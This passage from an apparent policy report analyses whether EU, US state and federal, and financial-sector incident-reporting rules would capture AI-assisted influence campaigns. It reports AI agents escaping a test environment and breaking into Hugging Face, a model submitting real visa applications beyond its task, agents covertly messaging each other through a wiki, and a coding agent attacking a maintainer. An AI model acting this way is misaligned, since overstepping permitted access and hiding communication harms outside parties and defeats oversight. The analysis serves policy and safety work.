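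That change came with the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. It did not change the duties for general-purpose models, so Article 55 applies in full today.

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73 either. *Entry into Force and Application* sets out the amended timetable, which delays three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 73 is in another chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists the duty to report serious incidents as in force from 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include nearly all the rules that make a system "high-risk", and a company can hardly owe reports about high-risk systems before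 the law classifies any as such. The most natural reading is that Article 73 is in force but will have almost nothing to apply to until December 2027.

The Commission's guidance on Article 73 doesn't appear to be final. The Commission published a draft in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, 2025). The draft covers only high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the Commission has published a reporting template, which Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* traces to the Code of Practice. The template sets out what a company should include in a report but doesn't settle whether an influence campaign is a serious incident.

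### The federal guidance of October 2026

No general US federal law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, note that other laws cover some cases. For example, listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.

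In October 2026 the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices for developers, including notifying the government.

The guidance's central concept is the control incident, in which an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set. There is no minimum level of harm, so an incident can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near misses, which are events that did not become control incidents but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives an example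 from Anthropic's tests. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over two separate months.

An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an "adversarial source" directed it. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent follows them, NIST, NSA and CISA treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the attack is not a control incident. This makes sense in guidance about agents that act without instructions, since the remedy for that problem differs from the remedy for a hostile customer. But it also excludes almost everything that people running foreign influence campaigns do with a chatbot. The near-miss category doesn't cover their activity either, because a near miss has to be close to a control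 incident.

Despite the exclusion, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, counts harms from misuse among the incidents that organisations have to manage. In a wider effort, the White House's new task force on advanced AI declared in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and appointed an official to design the process. Hoefer says the task force's interest extends to breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards), but the Dark Clark operators needed none of these for their progress reports.

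### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a brief by the AI governance institute GovAI, reports that California officials considered the incident below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

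In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied the state definition to the event soon afterwards and found it hard to satisfy. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the clause on deceptive models could apply. The agents had certainly bypassed their restrictions, but they may have used every available means to finish the task without hiding anything from OpenAI. The clause also requires that the test was not designed to elicit the behaviour. This was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and had presumably not planned an attack on a real company. The hardest requirement to meet was a materially increased risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage.

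Arnold and Llerena object that a company often cannot know whether a model was deceptive until somebody has investigated, and reports are supposed to prompt that investigation. The objection is even stronger for campaigns, because a developer that finds one fake expert cannot know how many more there are on other companies' services.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable in Europe but that future ones may not be. One possible gap concerns unreleased models. TNW points out that Article 55 applies once a model is on the market. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal one it had never released, but a publicly available model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved. If OpenAI had used only the unreleased model, the duty to report would have been easier to dispute.

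Another OpenAI case from 2026 looks more like a campaign. OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, discovered the activity. No single post mattered, and nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm. OpenAI nevertheless filed an incident report with the Commission. Neither side has explained which obligation the report was meant to satisfy, and the Commission has not disclosed when it received the report. The case shows that a company can treat thousands of trivial acts as one incident when it wants to. Grouping them was easy here because all the posts were in one place and all the agents belonged to OpenAI.

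### The port campaign, clause by clause

An influence campaign has neither of these advantages. Suppose the coastal country in the port example is an EU member, and the operators wrote their CVs, opinion pieces and forged memo with a chatbot whose developer is subject to all these laws.

| Rule | Clause | Result for the port campaign |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Access to model weights | Fails: the operators used the chatbot as ordinary customers |
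| State laws | Catastrophic risk | Fails on the amount of harm, on "single incident" and on the list of conduct |
| State laws | Loss of control | Fails: the model obeyed its users, and nobody was injured |
| State laws | Deception of the developer | Fails: the operators may have deceived the developer, but the model did not |
| Federal guidance | Control incident or near miss | Fails: the operators directed the model's actions |
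| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Fails: a general chatbot is not a high-risk system |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Death, infrastructure, property or environment | Fails: none of these results occurred |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Fundamental rights | Uncertain |

Lowering the amount of harm the state laws require would not be enough to make the campaign reportable. Suppose the country lost $2 billion because parliament postponed the lease. Much of that might be expected income rather than property, and a fall in the port company's share price would not count, because all three laws disregard lost equity value. Even if a court accepted the full sum as property damage, the campaign would still have to involve one of the three listed kinds of conduct, which do not include persuasion or forgery. Theft "by false pretense" comes closest, but it counts only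 if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here people chose every target and probably read every draft.

The term "single incident" is also hard to apply because the statutes don't define "incident". A lawyer could argue that a five-month campaign with one purpose is a single incident, and a developer's lawyer could just as reasonably reply that a website, eleven articles and a memo are thirteen separate incidents. Banking and network-security rules state when to count linked events together, but the state AI laws have no such rule. They specify no linking factor or time window, and the developer is the first to decide what the incident is.

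The developer would also have to know when the reporting period began. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected it in late September and that the police learned of it in early October. That incident was a single message with a date, whereas in the port campaign the developer might notice odd CVs in January, link the accounts in April and connect them to the memo in June. The fifteen days from "discovering" the incident could start at any of these points.

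None of these laws requires a developer to find out which state is responsible before it reports an incident.

### Fundamental rights and harmful manipulation

The EU's rights clause offers the best chance of making a grey-zone campaign reportable, but it applies only if the AI system led to a breach of a specific obligation under EU law. The Charter of Fundamental Rights mainly binds EU institutions and member states, so a foreign operator doesn't infringe it merely by misleading a parliament.

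More specific obligations fit parts of the campaign better. Data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, and the forged memo attributed a corrupt bargain to a real minister. If that law applies to the operators, who are abroad, the memo may well breach an obligation that exists to protect a fundamental right. Article 50 of the AI Act requires people who publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest to disclose its origin, unless a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception would probably cover the newspapers that printed the fake experts' articles, because their editors reviewed the articles and took responsibility for them.

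Even if the argument succeeded, the memo would be reportable but the eleven articles would not. The argument would also have to show an "incident or malfunctioning" of the AI system, as Article 3(49) requires. A chatbot that writes a memo on request has not malfunctioned. The OECD expressly counts deliberate misuse as a form of use, but the EU's definition leaves unclear whether such misuse qualifies. The Commission's draft guidance gives examples such as discriminatory lending and privacy violations, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). In such cases, the system itself causes the harm while its owner is using it for its normal purpose.

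The Code of Practice seems at first to fill the gap, because harmful manipulation is one of the four systemic risks that signatories must always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks. Harmful manipulation roughly means strategically distorting what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do. An operation aimed at a parliamentary vote fits this definition quite well.

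But the list of risks governs what a developer must study and reduce, mostly before release, while the Code's reporting deadlines apply to serious incidents. A developer that discovered the port campaign might have to reassess how well its model manipulates people, without having to report the campaign to the AI Office. It could also argue that the model added little, as OpenAI did about its October cases. The Code could therefore help regulators if a model turned out to be unusually good at persuasion, but it is less useful against competent people who use a chatbot to polish their English.

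The high-risk category also comes close to covering grey-zone campaigns. Annex III of the AI Act includes systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. From December 2027, the provider of such a system will have to report serious incidents under Article 73. But a system's intended purpose is what its provider declares, and no large developer markets its chatbot as a tool for swaying elections. A covert operator who built such a tool would be its provider, and would be unlikely to file a report. The port campaign would fall outside the category in any case, because parliament's vote on a lease isn't an election.

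### Narrow and wide thresholds

The narrow American threshold is easier to apply than a broader one and leads to fewer unnecessary reports. A compliance officer can tell whether people have died, but would struggle with a duty to report "attempts to manipulate public opinion", which could cover much of what advertising agencies and political parties do. Under such a duty, a company that faced a million-dollar penalty for missing a report, and none for sending an unnecessary one, would send many unnecessary reports. Most would concern honest customers writing about politics, whose drafts would end up with a government office.

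The number of reports would depend on what triggers the duty. OpenAI's 30 published cases average about one a month, which any state office could read, so a duty that began when a company's own investigators had confirmed a deceptive, coordinated operation would be manageable. But the reports would come late, and a company could avoid the duty by investigating less. Arnold and Llerena warn of the same incentive in laws that tie reporting to risk assessments without requiring a minimum standard for them.

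GovAI makes the case for wider thresholds mainly from the recent escapes of AI agents. The public learned of these through researchers, evaluators, victims and voluntary statements, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. Zaheed Kara, who wrote the brief, makes seven proposals:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use;
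3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to trace actions to particular AI agents;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. test "safe harbour" arrangements, which encourage companies to report early and candidly;
7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they carry out the plans, and share the lessons across the industry.

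Arnold and Llerena add that if a law requires reports only of mass death or enormous damage, governments will learn little from it that they would not hear anyway. They would require short reports for a wide range of incidents and more burdensome disclosures only for narrow categories. They think the best test is whether the information would change what officials or the public understand about the risks.

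These proposals would have made the Hugging Face incident reportable. Most would do little about the port campaign, because they address models that misbehave. A near-miss rule helps only if the law already recognises the kind of incident that was narrowly avoided, and it doesn't recognise influence campaigns. If SB 53 covered near misses, developers would have to report that a model almost killed fifty people, but not that one helped to invent three experts. To cover campaigns, legislators would first have to recognise misuse by a customer as a kind of incident, then decide how to count cumulative harm, which AI rules tend to miss.

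Some of the ideas would transfer well once that was done. Preserved data would let a developer reconstruct a campaign months after the first account opened. Arnold and Llerena also suggest periodic reports, in which companies could combine and anonymise incidents. A quarterly summary of suspected influence operations would suit slow campaigns much better than a 72-hour deadline. The officer would not have to choose a day on which the incident "occurred", and an authority could compare what several developers had seen. But the authority would need enough detail to match one company's operators with another's, and anonymised totals might not include it.

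### Models that anyone can download

All of this assumes that a developer can see what its customers do, as OpenAI can with ChatGPT. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, and the developer then sees neither the prompts nor internal reports like those that exposed Dark Clark.

The state laws apply equally to open-weight developers that have trained a sufficiently large model, but the duty to report begins only when a developer discovers an incident or learns enough to believe that one has occurred. A developer without records may learn of incidents only from news reports. The laws don't cover smaller open-weight models, which fall below the computing threshold, although a model no longer needs to be especially large to write a plausible opinion piece. Anyone can download Ministral 14B, the most compliant model in the test by Quelle and colleagues.

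In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) propose extending incident reporting from the developers that trained the models to the whole supply chain. They also want regulators to consider how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has, because a threshold based on computing power ignores all three. They are mainly concerned with AI agents rather than propaganda. One of their examples is University of Toronto research from June 2026, which showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

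For an influence campaign, the supply chain might include a company that rents out computing power, the host of the fake institute's website, the social media platforms and the newspapers. A cloud company knows who pays for its machines but usually not what those customers write. A platform can see that several hundred accounts share the same articles but may not be able to tell whether a person or a model wrote them. If the operators run the model on their own hardware, only the companies that distribute the results are left to report anything. They would have to recognise a campaign from its published material, without knowing which model produced it or whether the operators used AI at all.

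## Bank and network security rules that count linked incidents as one

Financial and network regulators already have rules for small events that matter only in combination. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers, payment firms and other financial companies to report major failures of their computer systems. Its definition of an incident, which Springlex's *Preamble Recitals* reproduces, includes "a series of linked events" that the company did not plan. The OECD's definition of an AI incident uses similar wording, but DORA also has a detailed regulation on when to combine incidents.

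### What makes one incident major

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the thresholds for 20 types of financial company. An incident must first affect a critical service, such as the systems behind an important function or a financial service that needs official authorisation. It must also cross at least two of these six thresholds:

| Criterion | What crosses the threshold |
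|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the clients using the service, or more than 100,000 of them; more than 30% of financial counterparts; more than 10% of average daily transactions by number or value; or any client or counterpart of special importance |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, a likely failure to meet regulatory requirements, or a likely loss of clients that matters to the business |
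| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime in systems that support critical or important functions |
| Geography | An impact in at least two EU countries |
| Data | Damage to data that harms the company's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Cost | More than €100,000 in costs and losses |

If an attacker breaks into the company's systems and could cause data losses, the company must report the incident to its supervisor even if it crosses none of the other thresholds. Most successful break-ins are therefore reportable on their own, and the rule on adding incidents together matters mostly for outages and mistakes.

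Under that rule, incidents that are individually too small to report count as one major incident if they meet three conditions:

1. They have occurred at least twice within six months.
2. They have the same apparent root cause.
3. Together they meet the test for a major incident.

Companies must check for such incidents every month, although microenterprises and firms under DORA's simplified regime are exempt. Another EU regulation, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 3 Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025), requires companies to provide the information in aggregated form.

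The Commission adopted the rule because repeated incidents can reveal serious weaknesses in how a company manages risk. The incidents are therefore linked by a fault inside the company, which the company can find and repair. Because the cause need only be "apparent", a bank can decide that two outages belong together before its engineers have finished investigating. The regulation's preamble refers to a "similar" cause, but the article requires the "same" one, and the article is binding.

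### Three small outages

Suppose 200,000 people use a bank's mobile app, which supports an important function. A fault in the login software locks some of them out three times. All the customers are in one country, no data is lost, nobody complains repeatedly and there is no press coverage. The number of failed payments is well below the reporting limits for transactions.

| | Downtime | Customers affected | Cost |
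|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | 50 minutes | 9,000 (4.5%) | €45,000 |
| 9 March | 45 minutes | 7,000 (3.5%) | €30,000 |
| 20 May | 40 minutes | 8,000 (4%) | €35,000 |
| All three | 135 minutes | 24,000 (12%) | €110,000 |
| January and March only | 95 minutes | 16,000 (8%) | €75,000 |
| Threshold | More than 120 minutes | More than 10% | More than €100,000 |

None of the outages crosses a threshold by itself, but together they cross three. Crossing two is enough to make them a major incident, so at its next monthly check the bank finds that it has one to report.

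Now suppose that builders caused the May outage by cutting a cable outside the data centre. The effect on customers and the bank's €35,000 loss are the same, but the outage no longer shares a cause with the other two. Only the January and March outages can be added together, and together they cross no threshold, so the bank has nothing to report. The result would be the same if the January or March outage were the one with a different cause.

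The totals are less certain than the table suggests, because the regulation requires the incidents to meet the criteria "collectively" but gives no formula. Costs add up, and downtime probably does. Customers add up only if they are different people. If the same group was locked out every time, the bank might count 9,000 customers instead of 24,000. It would still cross two thresholds, but a bank that also did not add up the downtime would cross only one and could avoid reporting.

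The time window can also be read two ways. If the third outage had come on 20 August, it would have been within six months of the March outage but not the January one. Read most naturally, the rule would then let the bank add together only two outages at a time, and no pair is large enough. But "at least twice within 6 months" could also mean that if two outages fall within six months of each other, the third counts too.

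The biggest judgement is how broadly to describe the cause. Describing it as "human error" would link a large share of a bank's incidents, while "a fault in line 212 of the login software" would link almost none. The bank makes this choice itself and has some interest in a narrow description.

### The same rule with a different threshold

The EU's general cybersecurity directive, NIS2, has an almost identical rule, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) applies to cloud and data centre companies, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks and several kinds of internet infrastructure. Incidents count as one if they have occurred at least twice within six months and have the same apparent root cause. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the same conditions in its summary.

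The collective threshold is simpler than DORA's because it measures only financial loss. Together, the incidents must have caused, or be capable of causing, a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of the company's annual turnover, whichever is lower. Companies check every quarter, rather than every month as under DORA.

If a cloud company had the same three partial outages as the bank, its €110,000 loss would be reportable only if its turnover was below €2.2 million. The number of customers affected and the length of the outages would not count, although both can make a single large outage reportable. A company could therefore have repeated outages that affect many customers over six months and not have to report them because it lost little money.

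Both EU rules help determine when the reporting period starts for an incident that builds up slowly, which the American AI laws leave unclear. Under NIS2, a company becomes aware of a significant incident when an initial assessment gives it "a reasonable degree of certainty" that one has occurred. A compulsory quarterly check requires the company to make that assessment on a predictable date, even if no single event seemed urgent, but the company may not discover the pattern until almost three months after the last outage.

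### Related occurrences under American securities law

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2023) requires listed companies to tell investors about cybersecurity incidents that are "material", meaning important to a reasonable investor's decisions. Its rule defines an incident to include "a series of related unauthorized occurrences" on a company's systems. The definition sets no minimum number of occurrences, time window or monetary threshold.

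The SEC had originally proposed a more demanding rule, with a separate duty to disclose small incidents that had become material in total. Many commenters objected. Some wrote that companies experience too many events to report them all to senior management, and that keeping and analysing records of past events would cost too much. Even a supporter of the proposal warned that incidents are so common that a strict reading could make the reports meaningless to shareholders. Other commenters suggested limits, such as counting only incidents from the preceding one or two years, or only those with the same attacker or the same vulnerability. One supporter argued that aggregation was needed because some attackers steal data over a long period.

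The SEC dropped the separate duty, accepting that it might require companies to have extensive controls to monitor every immaterial event. Instead, it added the words about a series to the definition of an incident, so that companies could not avoid disclosure by dividing an attack into pieces. It gave two examples of a series. In one, the same attacker makes many small attacks on a company, related in time and form, that are material together. In the other, several attackers exploit the same vulnerability and together seriously disrupt the business.

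A bank under DORA has to collect its small incidents and keep checking whether they add up to a major one. An American company can start from the damage, asking whether the intrusions behind it were related only once it finds that it has been materially affected. This takes much less work, but a build-up that has not yet hurt anyone can go unnoticed.

| | DORA | NIS2 regulation | SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
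| Minimum number | Two | Two | More than one |
| Linking factor | Same apparent root cause | Same apparent root cause | "Related", for example by attacker or vulnerability |
| Time window | Six months | Six months | None |
| Collective effect | The full test for a major incident | Financial loss | Material to investors |
| Who decides | The company, monthly | The company, quarterly | The company, with no fixed schedule |

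### How the rules have worked

In April 2026 five financial trade associations asked the SEC to delete "series" from its definition and to repeal the disclosure rule. In their letter, SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), they complained that companies cannot tell whether a series means repeated attacks by one attacker, similar attacks by several, or incidents with common features over a long period. The SEC's two examples answer much of this complaint. The associations' objection about time is stronger, because the rule doesn't settle whether incidents a year apart belong to the same series.

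The letter also describes over-reporting by companies afraid of being second-guessed. They sometimes filed the compulsory form before deciding whether an incident was material, or while stating that they expected no material impact. In May 2024 an SEC official reminded companies that the form was only for material incidents. Filings on it fell by more than half in 2025, and companies increasingly used a general-purpose form instead, making roughly 50 cyber-related filings on it since the reminder. The associations treat this as proof that the special form is unnecessary, but it could equally show that clearer guidance reduces over-reporting. The over-reporting is weak evidence against counting linked incidents as one, because the associations have an interest in fewer duties and don't trace any of the unnecessary filings to the words about a series.

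They also complain that extortionists have threatened to report victims to the SEC unless they pay a ransom. This complaint is specific to public disclosure, because a confidential report to a supervisor gives criminals much less to threaten with. That is a good reason to keep early reports of small events confidential.

Under DORA, financial companies report major incidents to supervisors, and the number reported in the first year does not seem large. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026) gives a total of 3,383 for 2025, an average of 0.18 per company. That is about nine a day across the EU. The total includes both single and recurring incidents, so it does not show how often small incidents added up to a major one.

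Some of the reported incidents were probably fairly mild. A&O Shearman's *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) notes that the supervisors did not see the total as a sign of structural weakness, because the direct impact on clients and transactions was generally limited. The law firm Pillsbury adds that reporting practices were inconsistent across the EU and that the supervisors planned to improve data quality in 2026. Precise thresholds evidently don't guarantee that companies in different countries will apply them the same way.

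Only about 10% of the reported incidents were related to cybersecurity, according to MLex's *ICT-related incidents report shows growing risk in EU's financial sector* (2026). DORA thus mostly collects reports of things that broke, and a root cause is a sensible way to link those, though finding one takes work. While the Commission was drafting the NIS2 regulation, the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked it in *Optimising NIS2 risk management and reporting compliance* (2024) to avoid overly detailed technical requirements, such as identifying an incident's root cause. The final regulation asks companies to identify the cause "where possible" when they review an incident afterwards.

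### From outages to influence campaigns

The port campaign, with thirteen acts in five months, would easily meet the counting requirements of DORA's rule. The requirement that the acts share a cause would be harder to meet.

Engineers look for the cause of an outage in their own logs, and they can test their answer by repairing the fault and seeing whether the outages stop. The opinion pieces are linked by a foreign state's wish to influence a vote, which the newspapers cannot look up. A covert campaign against the lease may look much like a sincere one, in which several people write about the lease in the same few months because parliament is about to decide it. A rule that linked acts by their apparent purpose would also cover real opponents of the lease, who have every right to organise. International lawyers face a related difficulty when they ask whether several small attacks had a common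 purpose.

The SEC's first example, the same attacker, is more promising. An AI company can see that the three experts' articles came from accounts with the same payment card and working hours without knowing what its customers want or which state pays them, so the link is again a technical one. This test would have worked for Dark Clark, whose operators shared accounts. But it may wrongly link unrelated campaigns run through one contractor's accounts, and it can miss a careful operator who uses separate accounts for each expert.

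Grouping incidents by shared vulnerability, the SEC's second example, would produce different groups. Several unrelated operators might use the same community page where anyone can post, or the same trick for getting round a model's safeguards. Counting their acts together would help the site's editors or the model's developer see what to repair, but it would not show a foreign ministry that it was facing a campaign, because there might not be one. The writers of a rule for AI incidents would have to decide which of these two kinds of reader it should serve. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) adapts DORA's shared root cause criterion to AI incidents by allowing for technical, capability and contextual causes.

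The effects are as hard to combine as the causes. Minutes, customers and euros can be added up, but eleven slanted articles and a forged memo have no common unit. If a legislator set the threshold at, say, ten articles, operators would learn to stop at nine on each service. A financial threshold like the one in NIS2 would be worse, because an AI company earns a subscription fee and loses no money when a customer uses its chatbot to write propaganda.

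NIS2 already covers social networks, where the port campaign's false accounts shared the articles. But social networks mainly have to report damage to their own service, such as an outage that affects more than 5% of their users in the EU, or a malicious attack on the data they hold. A few hundred false accounts that post articles are using the service much as any other customer does, so a platform could carry out its quarterly check correctly and find no incidents to add together.

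All three rules also depend on one company having the records. The bank in the example owns the app and the logs, and it recorded the losses in its own accounts. In the port campaign, the records are split among the AI company, the newspapers, the platform and the police. Even if each of them checked its own records every month, most would find one odd event or none.

Finance has a version of this problem too. If fifty banks used the same supplier and each had one 50-minute outage in the same week, none would have a recurring incident, because each would have had only one. Supervisors might never receive the fifty small reports that would reveal the pattern. DORA's exemption for the smallest companies leaves another gap. The same exemption in a rule about influence campaigns would do more damage, because the regional newspapers that printed the fake experts' articles may have only a few staff.

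To count a campaign spread over many victims, an authority would have to combine the incidents itself, and companies would have to report events to it that seem trivial to them. That would bring back the burden of monitoring small events, which helped persuade the SEC to drop its separate duty in 2023, and could produce many pointless reports. The records would also be more sensitive than a bank's records of its own systems, because they would describe what an AI company's customers write about politics.

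## A test of reporting criteria on ten AI incidents

An authority that combined events from many companies would need criteria for deciding which events belong together and which combinations matter. Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria and tested them on ten AI incidents. They describe this work in two papers from 2026. The longer paper explains the criteria and compares them with the law as it stood in April. The shorter one, for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML in Seoul, focuses on why rules of this kind miss incidents.

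The criteria are used to decide whether an incident needs an international response, which is a higher bar than a duty to file a first report. Each incident is assigned one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means that governments should coordinate across borders because harm has spread to several countries, stopping it requires action abroad, or permanent damage in one country has consequences in others. "Alert" means sharing information or offering help, for example by telling other developers that a safeguard has failed. "Discard" means that no international response is necessary, though a national authority might still want a report.

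### The eight criteria

An assessor works through the criteria in order and stops at the first one that settles the outcome.

1. **Was AI a causal factor?** The assessor discards the incident if AI clearly played no part. If the evidence is weak or disputed, the incident stays in while somebody investigates.
2. **Is the AI system in scope?** Some laws exclude whole fields, such as military AI.
3. **Does the incident meet a condition for immediate escalation?** There are three: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; theft of a dangerous model's weights, without confirmation that anyone has contained it; and a developer's loss of the ability to correct or shut down its system. Any of these leads to escalation even if nobody has been hurt.
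4. **Is the incident part of a broader pattern?** If it shares a root cause with a recent incident or near miss, the assessor treats them as one and adds up the harm.
5. **Has harm occurred, and how severe is it?** The assessor checks ten categories of harm, including privacy and democratic norms, and rates each on a five-level scale. Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic) in any one category leads to escalation.
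6. **Does the harm cross borders?** Confirmed harm in two or more countries leads to escalation. So does harm that is still spreading across a border, if it is irreversible or if containing it requires action abroad. Other harm that is spreading across a border leads to an alert.
7. **Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others?** If so, the assessor escalates the incident even if the harm has stopped spreading.
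8. **Was there a near miss?** An alert follows if the harm would have reached Level 4 or 5 and the same failure could affect other developers or countries. The assessor discards everything else.

The fourth criterion is an aggregation rule. It recognises three kinds of root cause, each with its own time window.

| Root cause | What the incidents share | Time window |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | A model, training dataset or other component | About 30 days |
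| Contextual | A way of deploying AI systems, or an affected group of people | About 60 days |
| Capability | A behaviour that appears in different models, such as flattery or persuasive targeting | About 90 days |

The windows differ because a fault in shared infrastructure shows up quickly, while a pattern across several companies takes longer to notice. All three are shorter than DORA's six months. (Gomez and colleagues summarize the shared cause and the six-month window in DORA as alternatives, but the regulation requires both.) The windows are probably too short for campaigns. An operator who acts four times a year at even intervals leaves 91 days between acts, so no two acts fall within even the longest window.

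The port campaign would mostly stay within the windows, because something happened nearly every month. The cause is more of a problem, because if the operators wrote everything with one chatbot, their acts would share a technical cause with all the other incidents involving that chatbot in the same month.

Under the sixth criterion, confirmed harm in two countries is enough at any severity, so a shopping chatbot that cost one customer in France and one in Spain ten euros each would qualify for an international response. Gomez and colleagues presumably expect assessors to use some judgement here, but their flowchart leaves little room for it.

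### How the ten incidents fared

For each incident, Gomez and colleagues asked whether the criteria would have led to escalation, at which step, and based on what evidence available at the time. They then varied the facts to see what would change the outcome. They compare the method to the tabletop exercises that cybersecurity teams use to practise for an attack. The incidents cover the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice, along with newer problems such as interactions between groups of AI agents.

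| Incident | Outcome | Deciding criterion |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude for espionage | Escalate | 5 (severity) |
| xAI's Grok produced sexualised images of real people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour | Escalate | 6 (borders) |
| An exposed database gave access to the accounts of AI agents on the platform Moltbook | Alert | 8 (near miss) |
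| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | 6 (borders) |
| A coding agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | 8 (near miss) |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | 1 (AI's role) |
| Israel's army reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | 2 (scope) |
| OpenAI allegedly did not tell police about a user's violent chats before a school shooting in Canada | Discard | 1 (AI's role) |
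| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign | Escalate | 5 (severity) |
| The Pravda network planted propaganda for AI models to learn from | Escalate | 5 (severity) |

Of the ten incidents, five were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. Small changes in the facts would often have changed the outcome. In the ricin case, nobody had established that the accused used AI, but confirmed help from a chatbot would have led to immediate escalation under the third criterion. The Moltbook case ended as an alert because the platform secured the database within hours of learning about the problem. If thieves had used the exposed access codes to make payments before then, the case would have been escalated.

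The discarded military case was potentially the most severe of the ten, and Gomez and colleagues suggest a way to refer such cases elsewhere instead of dropping them. The Canadian case failed the first criterion because ChatGPT was a possible source of warning about the shooting rather than a cause of it. The Peruvian school hoax might fail for the same reason.

The test is limited because Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents, wrote the criteria and applied them, with no independent answers to compare with their own. They accept that officials, developers and members of the public should now try the criteria in exercises. Nearly all the incidents were already well known, so the test also gives little idea of how many trivial ones would escalate. The count of five is generous, because the Pravda case is part of the Russian influence campaign and appears in both rows.

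The two versions also disagree about excluded fields and the Grok images. The long paper's description of the second criterion allows no excluded fields, but its test discards the military case for falling in one. The workshop paper explains that exclusions in existing law override the criteria. For the Grok images, the workshop paper attributes the escalation to the severity step, which it says worked once the assessor added the images together, but both papers rate the combined harm at Level 3, which is too low. The long paper attributes the escalation to the spread across borders and calls the severity criterion "essentially non-functional" for manipulation and psychological harm.

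One problem is that the criteria have no way to add harms of different kinds. An incident with Level 3 harm to each of privacy, dignity and democratic norms is still a Level 3 incident. This matters for influence campaigns, which tend to cause a little harm of several kinds. An official with a deadline may well find the criteria harder to apply than the people who wrote them did.

### Four Russian entries counted as one

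The influence campaign is the closest of the ten cases to a grey-zone campaign. Gomez and colleagues built it from four entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incidents reported mainly by the press. They link the entries through the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, which they describe as the campaign's funder and coordinator.

Three of the entries, Incidents 884, 929 and 968 in the AI Incident Database, form a sequence. Incident 884 concerns a GRU server and a Moscow institute, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. Incident 929 covers three campaigns before Germany's February 2025 election: Doppelgänger, which imitated the websites of real news outlets; Storm-1516, which specialised in fabricated videos of public figures; and Matryoshka. Incident 968 concerns the Pravda network. The fourth entry, Incident 727, is earlier, and Gomez and colleagues count it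 as part of the same operation.

They took the four entries through the criteria together:

1. AI was a cause, with high confidence, because the operators used it to mass-produce articles and videos.
2. Incident 884 would have been out of scope by itself, as a matter of military intelligence. It stayed in because the server's output reached ordinary AI systems.
3. None of the conditions for immediate escalation applied.
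4. The entries shared technical, capability and contextual causes, so they became one composite incident.
5. The combined harm, mainly to democratic norms, reached Level 4 or 5, and the incident escalated.

The sixth and seventh criteria would have supported the same result, since the campaign crossed borders and some of its effects looked permanent.

Joining the entries changed the outcome because the assessor could then rate the harm of the whole operation. One forged article or election video does limited damage, and an assessor who saw only Incident 884 would have discarded it. The benefit is less clear for the Pravda network, which was also escalated as a separate case, although Gomez and colleagues again took its connection to the other entries into account.

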